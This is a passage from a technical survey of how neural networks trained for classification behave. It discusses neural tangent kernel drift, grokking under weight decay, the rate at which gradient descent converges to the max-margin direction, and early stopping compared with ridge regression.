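The lower bound λ₀/(2n²) is small. Since λ₀ cannot exceed the average diagonal entry of K's matrix, for 1,000 examples the bound is at most half a millionth of that entry. The same argument works with λ₀/(2n), because changing every entry of an n × n matrix by at most that much shifts its eigenvalues by at most λ₀/2. But neither bound shrinks as the width grows. Yu and colleagues leave open how fast the kernel drifts and whether it tends to infinity, as their experiments suggest. In one experiment, a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons learned alternating labels on six points of a circle for 10,000 epochs. In another, a four-layer network of width 500 learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs.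 In both, the kernel kept changing throughout training.

The inequality for Kₜ(x, x) also gives an estimate of when the kernel must have drifted. K(x, x) does not depend on the width, so the kernel must have changed substantially once an output reaches order √m. While the kernel description holds, the loss falls roughly like 1/t and the outputs grow like ln t, so the outputs reach order √m after about exp(c√m) steps for some constant c. Ji and Telgarsky's horizon also has √m in the exponent. Their network is different, since they train only the hidden layer, but the agreement suggests that √m is the right scale and that only the constant in front is loose.

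### The order of the two limits

Ji and Telgarsky fix the number of steps and make the network wide. Yu and colleagues fix the width and let the number of steps grow. A toy formula shows how both results can hold. Suppose that the drift of the kernel after t steps at width m were

min{1, ln t/√m}.

After a million steps, ln t is 13.8, so the drift is 0.14 at width 10,000 and 0.0014 at width 100 million. At any finite width the drift eventually reaches 1, though at width 10,000 this takes e¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 3 × 10⁴³. The limiting drift is therefore 0 if the width m goes to infinity first and 1 if the time t does. If both grow together, the limit depends on whether √m grows faster than ln t.

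The theorem of Yu and colleagues supports the claim that neural tangent kernel theory does not apply to classification when training continues indefinitely. Their broader conclusion, that the theory does not apply to classification, does not follow, because every real run ends and the kernel description can be accurate up to the last step.

### Two ways to remove the time limit

Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, show that a small change to the loss or the targets keeps a classifier in the kernel regime for all time. One option is to add a penalty (ρ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ holds all the weights and θ₀ their initial values. Gradient flow never increases the loss plus the penalty, so the penalty can never exceed the initial loss. If the initial outputs are zero, the summed loss over 1,000 examples starts at 693, and with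 ρ = 0.01 the weights always stay within a distance of about 372 from θ₀.

This bound doesn't depend on the time or the width m. In a smooth wide network, the gradient changes by at most order (ln m)ᶜ/√m per unit of distance in parameter space, for some constant c, so wider networks are closer to linear within a ball of fixed radius. Plenk and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the outputs of the network and its linear model differ by at most a constant times (ln m)ᶜ/√m at every time and for every input in a bounded region.

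A strong penalty can prevent separation. For a linear model with margin γ that starts from zero, the comparison vector of length s/γ has a penalised loss of at most n·e⁻ˢ + ρs²/(2γ²). If this is below ln 2, the minimiser of the penalised loss classifies every example correctly. In the running example, s = 9 guarantees this for ρ up to 0.00014. A penalty that weak allows the weights to move about 3,100 instead of 372, so the network has to be wider.

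The alternative is to use targets that give every class a positive probability, as label smoothing does. With targets of 0.95 for the correct class and 0.05 for the other, for example, the loss has its minimum at an output of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 instead of at infinity, so the outputs stop growing and the weights stop moving without a penalty. Weaker smoothing requires a wider network because the loss is flatter around its minimum. Its curvature there is 0.0475 for a target of 0.95 and 0.001 for a target of 0.999.

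Plenk and colleagues repeated the experiment with odd and even digits and tracked the kernel at three inputs. With ordinary labels, the kernel diverged, as Yu and colleagues had found. With label smoothing, it settled at a value clearly different from its initial one. With a penalty of 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even though the network was not especially wide. The theorem covers gradient flow and smooth activations, so it excludes ReLU networks. It applies to the outputs before the softmax, which turns them into probabilities. In a small example with three classes, the kernel of the outputs stayed constant while the kernel of the probabilities changed.

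### Separation beyond the kernel regime

A network can leave the kernel regime and still separate the data. Telgarsky (2022), in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*, proves this for a two-layer ReLU network in which both layers learn. The analysis still relies on an NTK margin γ, defined for both layers, but it lets the weights move by order √m, where m is the width. In the same parameterisation, the kernel regime allows only movement that does not grow with m.

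The network is f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, vⱼᵀx). The output weights aⱼ start with variance 1/m, which takes the place of a 1/√m factor in front of the sum, and the entries of vⱼ start with variance 1/d, where d is the input dimension. Initially, the hidden weights together have a norm of about √m and the output weights only about 1. For stochastic gradient descent with one fresh example per step, Telgarsky's theorem limits the total movement to 80η√m/γ. At the largest learning rate it allows, η = γ²/6400, the limit is γ√m/80.

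With a margin of 0.1 this is √m/800, about an eighth of a percent of the length of the hidden weights. But the gradient points almost entirely along the output weights, and √m/800 exceeds their initial length when the network has more than 640,000 neurons. At such widths, features computed at initialisation may be a poor guide to the trained network.

The claim about order √m is correct, but its constants are small. Telgarsky notes that the first gradient has a length of at least γ√m, so a single step is enough to leave the kernel regime. At γ = 0.1 and the largest allowed learning rate, the guaranteed length of that step is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷√m, which exceeds 1 only above 4 × 10¹³ neurons.

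The proof uses Novikoff's perceptron argument instead of carefully counting switching neurons, which lowers the required width from order 1/γ⁸ to order 1/γ². For a test error of 10% at γ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 2.6 million examples and 154 million neurons.

The results for gradient flow are more informative about the time limit. For a training time t, a width of (640 ln(t/δ)/γ)² is enough to bring the average training loss down to 1/(5t). Solving for t gives a time limit of δ exp(γ√m/640). The exponent again contains √m, but at γ = 0.1 the coefficient of √m is 400 times the one in Ji and Telgarsky's theorem. By this result, a training time of 289 and 4.3 billion neurons are enough to separate 1,000 examples. This time is not comparable with the earlier values of ηt, because the gradients in this parameterisation are larger by a factor of order √m.

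Another theorem in the paper has no time limit. If the width is at least (640 ln(n/δ)/γ)², or 5.4 billion neurons in the running example, gradient flow reaches a distance of γ√m/32 from the initial weights and never comes closer again. From then on, the margin, measured relative to the squared length of the weights, stays at or above γ²/4096, so all training examples remain correctly classified however much the kernel changes. The bound on the test error has a factor of 1/γ² when the flow first reaches that distance, and a weaker factor of 1/γ⁴ at later times.

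The margin in these theorems is the NTK margin, which differs from the linear margin. Data with a linear margin of 0.1 are guaranteed an NTK margin of only 0.1/32 here, so the required width is about 1,000 times what it would be for an NTK margin of 0.1.

### Initialisation scale and training loss

Large initial weights have much the same effect as a large width. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, asked how small the training loss must become before a network with large initial weights leaves the kernel regime. They studied a diagonal linear network, whose output is

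f(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) xᵢ.

A diagonal linear network is a linear classifier with weights wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², but gradient flow acts on u and v instead of w. Every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α, so the initial output is zero for every α.

The flow has a simple form. Each uᵢ grows at a rate proportional to itself, and vᵢ shrinks at the same relative rate, so

wᵢ = 2α² sinh(4Gᵢ),

where Gᵢ is the total push on coordinate i, meaning the negative gradient with respect to wᵢ added up over time. While 4Gᵢ is below about 1, the hyperbolic sine is close to a straight line and wᵢ is proportional to the push, as in an ordinary linear model. Gradient flow then approaches the usual max-margin direction, which is also the kernel solution. When wᵢ becomes much larger than 2α², it grows exponentially with the push, and coordinates with a slightly larger push pull far ahead of the others. This favours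 sparse weights. The limit is then the classifier with the largest margin relative to the sum of the absolute weights, the ℓ₁ norm, instead of their length.

The change begins when the weights reach order α². The outputs are then also of order α², so the training loss is about exp(−α²), up to a constant in the exponent. For a network with D layers, Moroshko and colleagues prove that the boundary is at a loss of exp(−Θ(α^D)), where Θ hides a constant factor. As with width, the outcome depends on the order of the limits. Taking α to infinity first gives the kernel solution, while training forever at a fixed α gives the sparse one.

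At realistic values of α, the boundary can lie at an extremely small loss. On a data set of three points, a two-layer network with α = 100 begins to leave the kernel solution only at a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. With α = 1, the network starts outside the kernel regime but comes close to the sparse solution only at a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is smaller than any positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can represent. Moroshko and colleagues could simulate this only by dividing each gradient by the loss. At a constant learning rate, the loss after t steps falls roughly like 1/t, so no run could reach these losses.

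Real training with a moderate α therefore ends between the kernel solution and the sparse one. In the simulations, runs with large α first approached the kernel solution and then followed a path of intermediate solutions towards the sparse one, while runs with small α headed towards the sparse one more directly. Deeper networks came close to the sparse solution at a higher loss than shallower ones. The proof that runs follow the intermediate path assumes that the examples closest to the decision boundary stay the same. When those examples change, the simulated runs leave the path.

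### The switch caused by weight decay

Weight decay, the penalty (κ/2)‖θ‖² on the size of the weights, ends the kernel regime at a predictable time because it pulls the weights towards zero and away from their initial values θ₀. The same penalty centred on θ₀ preserves the regime by holding the weights near those values.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, analysed networks whose initial weights are α times a fixed vector, for large α and small κ. Gradient flow fits the data early on, after which the weights shrink like αe^(−κηt) while their direction hardly changes. In a two-layer network, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by its square, so a small change in direction has its effect on the output amplified by a factor of order

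(αe^(−κηt))².

With α = 100 this factor starts at 10,000, so a tiny change in the direction of the weights can fit every label. While the factor is large, the network behaves like a linear model on its initial gradients, although its weights may have lost most of their length. The factor falls to 1 at training time (ln α)/κ. After that, fitting the labels requires a large change of direction, and the kernel description fails.

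Lyu and colleagues prove that this switch is sharp. For any constant c between 0 and 1, the network at training time (1 − c)(ln α)/κ is the max-margin classifier on its initial gradients, in the limit of large α. By time (1 + c)(ln α)/κ, its direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin the network itself can attain, which are necessary but not sufficient for the maximum. The theorem assumes the exponential loss, a smooth network and an initial output of zero.

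### Delayed generalisation

If the kernel solution generalises badly and the later solution generalises well, test accuracy stays low long after the network has fitted its training data, and then it jumps. Alethea Power and colleagues described this delayed jump in 2022 on modular arithmetic problems, such as modular addition, and called it grokking.

Lyu and colleagues reproduced it with addition modulo 97. They trained a two-layer ReLU network of width 1,024 on 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs, using full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy was still near chance. After about ten times as many steps, test accuracy jumped to 100%.

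The step counts fit the proposed mechanism. Ten million steps at this learning rate are a training time of 20,000, or 2/κ, in which weight decay alone would shrink the weights to about 14% of their initial size. After a million steps it would have removed only 18%. Enlarging the initial weights from 1 to 100 times the standard scale delayed the jump, and by the formula the delay should be (ln 100)/κ, or 23 million steps. Stronger weight decay made the jump happen earlier, but once the decay exceeded a small threshold, the network could no longer fit its training data. With no weight decay, the network still eventually learned the task, but test accuracy rose gradually.

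A second experiment can be compared more directly with the theorem. Lyu and colleagues trained a factorised matrix model to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, with α = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and the same weight decay. In the kernel regime the model fills every unobserved entry with zero. The model fitted the observed entries in about 10 steps, and its test loss dropped after about a million. The formula gives 230,000 steps, which is too low by a factor of about four.

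Weight decay is not the only possible cause of the delay. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that a network first fits the data with its initial features and learns better ones later, and they name three conditions for a delay:

- The labels are poorly aligned with the leading eigenvectors of the initial kernel, so the initial features suit the task badly.
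- The data set is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that the test loss follows the training loss from the start.
- The network starts in the kernel regime.

The last condition suggests a remedy. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear models of networks, training can start outside the kernel regime if the initial weights are smaller, the output scale is smaller or the targets are larger. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, this removed the delay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise describes a fast phase that ends near the kernel solution and a slow phase that leads away from it. In this account, weight decay triggers or speeds up the slow phase. Without weight decay, the slow phase tends to come much later and less abruptly.

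Researchers disagree about whether the length of the weights causes the jump or only changes alongside it. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose that the delay is proportional to 1/(ηκ) times the logarithm of the ratio between the squared weight lengths before and after the jump. This formula has the same form as the result of Lyu and colleagues, and it roughly matched 293 runs on small algorithmic tasks. But in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the weights at a fixed length throughout training and found that the network generalised at every length they tried near the usual one. Each 10% increase in length roughly doubled the delay. The length therefore seems to control the speed of the change but not to act as a threshold. The effect was weaker in networks that normalise their activations,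 and other groups have reported delayed generalisation while the weights were growing.

### When longer training ruins test accuracy

Depending on the data, the switch from the kernel solution to the later one can improve or worsen generalisation. Lyu and colleagues showed both outcomes with the same diagonal linear network.

In the favourable case, the label depended on only 3 of 100,000 input coordinates, and the network was trained on 256 examples. Ignoring constants, the max-margin classifier of the kernel regime needs about 300,000 examples for this task, while the sparse classifier that follows it needs about 100. Test accuracy was poor until the network switched to the sparse classifier, then rose to 100%.

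In the unfavourable case, the inputs were Gaussian points pushed apart along a random direction to leave a gap of width 25, and each point's label depended on its side of the gap. The ordinary max-margin classifier finds such a direction easily, even from the 32 examples used here. But a random direction is spread over all the coordinates, so a preference for sparse weights leads away from it. The network first reached 100% accuracy on both the training and the test data. After the switch, with weight decay still applied, its training loss stayed small, but its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%.

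## What further training does after separation

Gradient descent keeps updating w after the last training error disappears, because the gradient of the logistic loss is still nonzero. Each correctly classified example keeps a small positive weight in the update, so on separable data every step still moves w along the max-margin direction w*.

The direction of the weight vector w changes because the examples stop contributing equally. When the outputs are large, an example with output zᵢ has a weight in the update close to exp(−zᵢ). Two examples with outputs 5 and 6 differ in weight by a factor of about 2.7. If w becomes ten times longer, the outputs are 50 and 60, and the factor is about 22,000. The examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, eventually supply almost the whole update. Soudry and colleagues point out that the limiting direction must then be a sum of support vectors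 with non-negative coefficients, which is the optimality condition for the largest margin.

The argument depends on the exponential tail of the loss. If the example weights decayed as a power of zᵢ instead, making w ten times longer would not change their ratios, so examples far from the decision boundary would keep their influence. With such losses, gradient descent does not in general converge to the max-margin direction.

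### Three rates

The rates are easiest to derive for the exponential loss exp(−z), which behaves like the logistic loss once all outputs are large. The short proof for the loss and the norm comes from Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*. With this loss, the negative gradient is L times a weighted average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. That average has length at most 1, and its component along w* is at least γ, so the gradient's length is between γL and L. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, which means that 1/L rises at a rate between γ² and 1. Starting from w = 0, where L = 1, this gives

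1/(1 + ηt) ≤ L(wₜ) ≤ 1/(1 + γ²ηt).

The upper bound on the loss also bounds the norm of the weights from both sides. No output can exceed ‖w‖, so L is at least exp(−‖w‖), and ‖w‖ is therefore at least ln(1 + γ²ηt). The weights move at a speed of at most L, and integrating this over time shows that ‖w‖ is at most ln(1 + γ²ηt)/γ². After a million steps at η = 1 with margin 0.1, the loss is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ and the norm is between 9 and 921.

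For the direction, Soudry and colleagues write the weights as

wₜ = (w*/γ) ln t + ρₜ

and show that the residual ρₜ stays bounded on almost every data set. On the support vectors, the first term gives an output of exactly ln t, so their weights fall like 1/t. This matches the rate at which the first term itself grows, and the residual only has to adjust the proportions between them. Every other example has an output of at least (1 + c) ln t for some c > 0, and its weights add up to a finite total over the whole run.

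The component of w along w* grows like (ln t)/γ while the perpendicular component stays bounded, so the angle between w and w* shrinks like 1/ln t. The misalignment, defined as 1 minus the cosine of this angle, shrinks like 1/ln²t. On exceptional data sets the perpendicular component can grow like ln ln t, which adds a factor of (ln ln t)² to the misalignment. The margin that w achieves approaches γ at the rate 1/ln t.

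### The number of steps to the limit

Solving the last rate for t shows that reaching a misalignment of δ takes about exp(c/√δ) steps, where c depends on the data. Making δ a hundred times smaller multiplies the exponent by about ten.

The data set with one awkward example has 999 examples at (1, 0) and one at (−0.98, 0.199). Late in training, the single example and the large group must contribute equally to the gradient. The single example therefore needs 999 times the weight of each example in the large group, so its output has to stay lower by ln 999, or 6.9. This fixed difference keeps w about 3.5 to one side of the line through w*, while the component of w along w* grows like 10 ln t − 74. At η = 1 the path is as follows.

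| Steps | Misalignment (1 − cosine) | Margin achieved, as a share of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 220,000 (separation) | 0.005 | 0% |
| 1.9 million | 0.0013 | 50% |
| 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00005 | 90% |
| about 10¹⁵³ | 0.0000005 | 99% |

At a million steps per second, reaching 90% of the maximum margin would take 50,000 years. The cosine similarity between w and w* also makes the classifier look better than it is, because w is already within 6 degrees of w* when its margin is still zero.

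The general rate also depends on the logarithm of the sample size. In *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) proved that with a constant learning rate, the distance between the two directions after t steps on n examples shrinks like ln n/ln t, and that this rate is tight in both n and t. Ignoring the constant in the exponent, reducing the distance to ε therefore takes on the order of n^(1/ε) steps, or 10³⁰ for 1,000 examples and ε = 0.1.

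Because the norm keeps growing, the loss on any held-out example that the max-margin classifier gets wrong increases like ln t. In the CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues, the validation loss rose from 0.52 after 50 passes over the data to 0.55 after 100 and 1.18 after 4,000, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. A rule that stops training when the validation loss starts to rise would have ended this run long before separation. Most of the improvement in validation error came before separation. Between passes 2,000 and 4,000, when the training error was already zero, the validation error fell only from 8.92% to 8.9%.

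### Rough alignment comes early

Reaching rough agreement with w* takes far less time than the table suggests. By the main theorem in Bao's paper, which covers this early phase for gradient flow on the exponential loss, the misalignment falls to δ within a time of order exp(exp(−δ)), compared with roughly exp(1/√δ) for the asymptotic rate. The theorem holds only for δ above a threshold that depends on the data. This threshold is at most 1 − γ, and it can be as low as 1 − √γ if the average example points almost exactly along w*. At a margin of 0.1, the theorem therefore covers cosines up to 0.1 in general and 0.32 in the best case, which correspond to angles down to about 84 and 72 degrees.

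Most of the dependence on the data is in constants that the headline rate omits. Since δ is between 0 and 1, exp(exp(−δ)) only varies between 1.4 and 2.7, so the time alignment takes depends mainly on these constants. In the explicit bound, the misalignment falls like (κγ²/2) ln ln t, where κ is at most γ. For a margin of 0.8 and an average example with margin 0.9, the bound gives a training time of about 700 for w to turn from 90 degrees to 60 degrees away from w*. For a margin of 0.1, the bound on the time needed to reduce the misalignment by 0.1 has more than 10⁸⁵ digits.

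Bao also proves a lower bound on the misalignment, which can fall from its initial value V₀ by an amount that grows at most like (2√V₀/γ²) ln ln t. Both bounds contain ln ln t, but they depend on γ very differently. At margin γ = 0.1 and V₀ = 1, the coefficient in the lower bound is 200. The misalignment can never exceed 2, so the bound excludes almost nothing.

The result extends to the logistic loss and to discrete steps. For 1,000 examples and an initial loss of ln 2, the logistic version replaces κγ² with a quantity about 300 million times smaller. The discrete version requires a learning rate of order γ² or less, which rules out η = 1 at margin 0.1.

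In simulations, gradient descent aligned with w* much faster than the theorem guarantees. On 50 points in the plane with margin 0.1, it reached a cosine of 0.1 after 36 steps, 0.32 after 39 and 0.999 after 195. The learning rate was about 0.001, so 195 steps correspond to a training time of only 0.19. These runs started very close to w = 0, where all examples have nearly equal weight, so the first updates point along the average example. That direction was probably already close to w* on these data.

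If gradient descent starts exactly at zero, the cosine between w and w* is at least γ from the first step onward. As in Novikoff's perceptron argument, each step increases the component of w along w* by at least γ times the most that step can add to the length of w.

Rough alignment does not imply separation either. On the data set with the awkward example, the cosine is 0.1 after one step and 0.32 after about 7,800 steps, but separation takes 220,000 steps.

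### Normalised steps

Dividing each gradient by the current loss, much as the adaptive rates of Zhang and colleagues do, also speeds up convergence to the max-margin direction. With the exponential loss and a learning rate of 1, each update moves w by a weighted average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. Ji and Telgarsky observed that the weights follow mirror descent, an optimisation method that here minimises the length of this average. The shortest possible average has length γ and points along w*.

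Their estimates lead to an explicit bound in a few lines. Let aₖ be the length of the average at step k. Starting from w = 0, the logarithm of the summed loss begins at ln n and falls over t steps by at least Σaₖ² − 1/2. Every output is at least minus this logarithm, so the smallest output is at least Σaₖ² − ln n − 1/2. The length of w is at most Σaₖ and at least γt, and every aₖ is at least γ. Dividing the smallest output by the length gives

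margin achieved ≥ γ − (ln n + 1/2)/(γt).

For 1,000 examples whose largest possible margin is 0.1, gradient descent with normalised steps comes within 74/t of that margin after t steps. It therefore separates any such data set within about 740 steps, and reaches 90% of the largest margin within 7,400 steps and 99% within 74,000. At a constant learning rate, gradient descent needs 1.6 × 10¹⁸ steps to reach 90% on the data set with the awkward example.

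Nacson and colleagues had earlier analysed normalised steps that shrink like 1/√t, for which the shortfall falls like ln t/√t. In the running example, their explicit bound on the steps needed to reach 90% of the margin is about 67 million. Later methods converge faster than 1/t. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (2021) adds momentum and reaches a rate of about 1/t², and *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023) obtains an exponential rate by also enlarging the weights during training.

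All these methods quickly drive the loss below the smallest positive number a computer can store. After 74,000 normalised steps in the running example, the loss is around 10⁻³²⁰, so an implementation has to compute the example weights from differences between outputs instead of dividing one tiny number by another.

Normalised gradient descent converges to the same limit as gradient descent, but faster, whereas some other optimisers converge to a different limit. Using only the sign of each gradient coordinate favours a margin measured in a different norm, and *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that the margin Adam favours depends on its learning-rate schedule.

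### Networks whose output scales with a power of the weights

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by cᴸ. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. As with a linear classifier, only the direction of the weights θ affects the predicted class. The natural measure of margin is therefore the normalised margin, which is the smallest value of label times output over the training examples, divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ.

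Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved what happens once the summed loss S falls below a threshold at some step. The threshold is 1 for the exponential loss and ln 2 for the logistic loss, which is the separation test from earlier sections. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. For the exponential loss it is

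ln(1/S)/‖θ‖ᴸ,

which is below the normalised margin by at most (ln n)/‖θ‖ᴸ.

The proof for gradient flow compares the relative growth rates of the numerator and the denominator. Let v be the inner product of θ and −∇S. The numerator's rate is ‖∇S‖²/(S ln(1/S)) and the denominator's is Lv/‖θ‖². Homogeneity gives v = LΣqᵢ exp(−qᵢ), where qᵢ is the label times the output for example i. Each qᵢ is at least ln(1/S), so v is at least LS ln(1/S), and the numerator's rate is therefore at least L‖∇S‖²/v. Since v is at most ‖∇S‖·‖θ‖, this lower bound is at least the denominator's rate.

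The argument holds only if ln(1/S) is positive, so the loss must first fall below 1. The smoothed margin can stop growing only where the gradient is parallel to the weights. The weight directions where this happens are the stationary points of the problem of maximising the normalised margin, and Lyu and Li show that every limit of the direction of θ is one of them.

A stationary point need not be the best one. Take the network f(x) = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂ and a single positive example at (1, 0.5). The best direction puts all the weight on u₁ and has a normalised margin of 1. If u₁ starts at exactly zero, its gradient is always zero, so training converges to the direction with all the weight on u₂, whose margin is 0.5. If u₁ starts at 0.001 and u₂ at 1, u₁ eventually overtakes u₂, but only when the output exceeds a million, which no run at a constant learning rate reaches.

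The direction may also fail to converge. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which it keeps moving around a circle. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out in 2020 for a class of functions that includes common networks.

After the threshold, the loss falls like 1/(t (ln t)^(2−2/L)) and the norm grows like (ln t)^(1/L). With L = 1 these are the linear rates, and in deeper networks the norm grows even more slowly. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits for 10,000 passes over the data. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 at the end and still rising slowly. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. The larger rates also made the classifier more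 robust to small changes in the input, but this does not establish whether a larger margin reduces test error.

### Networks that are only nearly homogeneous

Bias terms, residual connections and smooth activations such as GELU break exact homogeneity. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extend the result to networks in which the departure from homogeneity grows more slowly with the weights than the output does. Let M be the order of the leading part of the output, and let p(‖θ‖) be a polynomial of degree at most M − 1 that limits the size of the rest. The average exponential loss must fall below

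exp(−p(‖θ‖))/n

at some step. After that, a modified margin increases, the norm diverges and the direction converges. For networks with smooth enough gradients, the limit is a stationary point of the margin problem for the leading part alone.

The extra factor can make the entry condition much stricter. One example is a single neuron with a residual connection, f(x) = wᵀx + a·max(0, wᵀx), and inputs of length one. The leading part has order 2, and the remainder wᵀx is at most ‖θ‖, so the loss has to fall below exp(−‖θ‖)/n. If the normalised margin is m, the loss is about exp(−m‖θ‖²), so the condition holds only once ‖θ‖ exceeds roughly 1/m. With 1,000 examples, the loss must fall to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ if m = 0.1, and to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ if m = 0.01. Gradient descent with a constant learning rate could reach the first loss in a long run, but not the second.

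The class covers many practical designs, including residual networks without batch normalisation. It excludes normalisation layers and softmax attention, and therefore standard transformers. For gradient descent the theorem allows any learning rate η, but the loss must also fall to order 1/η, as in the large-step results for linear classifiers. Cai, Zhou and their co-authors prove that if the leading part can separate the data, some sufficiently large weights satisfy the entry condition. They prove that training reaches such weights in only one case, a small two-layer example with symmetric data.

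### Stochastic steps and the entry condition

Lyu and Li's theorem for discrete steps requires the full gradient and a smooth network, which excludes ReLU. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, remove both restrictions for homogeneous networks. They prove that, with a constant learning rate of any size, the direction of the weights approaches the set of stationary points of the normalised margin. A constant rate is enough because the gradients shrink while the weights grow, so each step changes the weights' direction less and less.

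Schechtman and Schreuder's entry condition is stronger in a different way. With the full gradient and small steps, the data remain separated once the loss falls below the threshold. A random batch can push an example back across the boundary, so they assume that the normalised margin stays above some positive constant from some step onwards. They do not prove that training reaches such a phase.

Each of these network theorems applies only once the training loss is low enough, and zero training error does not guarantee that. In the CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues, the training loss after 4,000 passes was still about 0.00003, twice Lyu and Li's threshold of (ln 2)/50,000 for the average loss. Lyu and Li's theorem would therefore not have covered any part of the run, even if the network had met all the other assumptions.

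## Early stopping as a penalty on the size of the weights

On separable data, the weights grow for as long as training continues. Stopping at step t limits their norm, and so does adding a penalty (ρ/2)‖w‖² to the loss and training to convergence. The two limits roughly agree when ρ = 1/(ηt), where η is the learning rate. At η = 1, stopping after 100 steps acts like a penalty of strength ρ = 0.01, and stopping after a million steps acts like one of strength 0.000001.

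### Squared loss: the same patterns in the same order

With the squared loss, the penalised problem is ridge regression, and both solutions have formulas. Take the part of the labels that lies along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix K with eigenvalue λ. Each gradient step multiplies its residual by 1 − ηλ/n, so after t steps gradient descent has fitted the fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ/n)ᵗ.

For ridge regression, setting the gradient of the penalised loss to zero gives ρw = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ, where rᵢ is the residual on example i. Along the eigenvector, the fitted part is therefore λ/(nρ) times the residual, so the fitted fraction is λ/(λ + nρ). The table compares the two for 1,000 examples, η = 1 and ρ = 1/t.

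| Eigenvalue λ | Gradient descent, t = 100 | Ridge, ρ = 1/100 | Gradient descent, t = 2,000 | Ridge, ρ = 1/2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.997% | 90.9% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 63.4% | 50.0% | 100% | 95.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 86.5% | 66.7% |

Early-stopped gradient descent and ridge regression both fit patterns with large eigenvalues first, and fit those with small eigenvalues only after more steps or under a weaker penalty. *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, 2007) describes both methods as low-pass filters. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that, for a small learning rate, gradient descent always fits more than ridge regression, but never more than 1.3 times as much. The two weight vectors are therefore never more than about 7.5 degrees apart.

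Ali and colleagues also found the penalty that reproduces gradient descent exactly. It has a different strength along each eigenvector. Writing s for λ/n, the strength is

s / ((1 − ηs)⁻ᵗ − 1).

At t = 100 in the table, the equivalent penalty is 0.0095 for λ = 1, 0.0058 for λ = 10 and 0.000003 for λ = 100. The rule 1/(ηt) = 0.01 is accurate for patterns that training has barely begun to fit, but it gives far too strong a penalty for those already fitted.

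This difference matters when the true signal lies in the strong patterns and the weak ones carry mostly noise. Gradient descent needs 66 steps to fit 99.9% of the pattern with λ = 100, and by then it has fitted 6% of the pattern with λ = 1. Ridge regression needs a penalty of 0.0001 to fit the strong pattern equally well, and it then fits 91% of the weak one. Yao and colleagues call this limitation saturation. Beyond a certain smoothness of the target, the error bound for ridge regression stops improving, while the bound for early stopping continues to improve.

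In other cases ridge regression is slightly better. Ali and colleagues measured risk as the expected squared distance between the estimated and true weights. When the ridge penalty is matched to the stopping time, the risk of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for any inputs and stopping time. If the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, no stopping time beats the best ridge penalty, but the risk at the best stopping time is at most 22% higher. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 input dimensions, it was 0.4% higher.

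Two recent papers on linear regression differ on whether early stopping or an explicit penalty is better. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that a well-chosen penalty can be nearly statistically efficient but a well-chosen stopping time cannot. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) is subtitled *Implicit Regularization Dominates Explicit Regularization*. Given the two cases above, neither ranking can hold for every target.

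Early stopping takes less computation to tune than a ridge penalty. Raskutti and colleagues point out that solving a kernel ridge problem takes on the order of n³ operations for each penalty, while a gradient step takes n² and a single run covers every stopping time up to its last step. For 1,000 examples, one ridge solution takes about as many operations as 1,000 gradient steps.

The same formulas describe a wide network trained on the squared loss in the kernel regime. Stopping early then acts like the explicit penalty that Plenk and colleagues put on the distance from the initial weights.

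### Logistic loss: within 45 degrees

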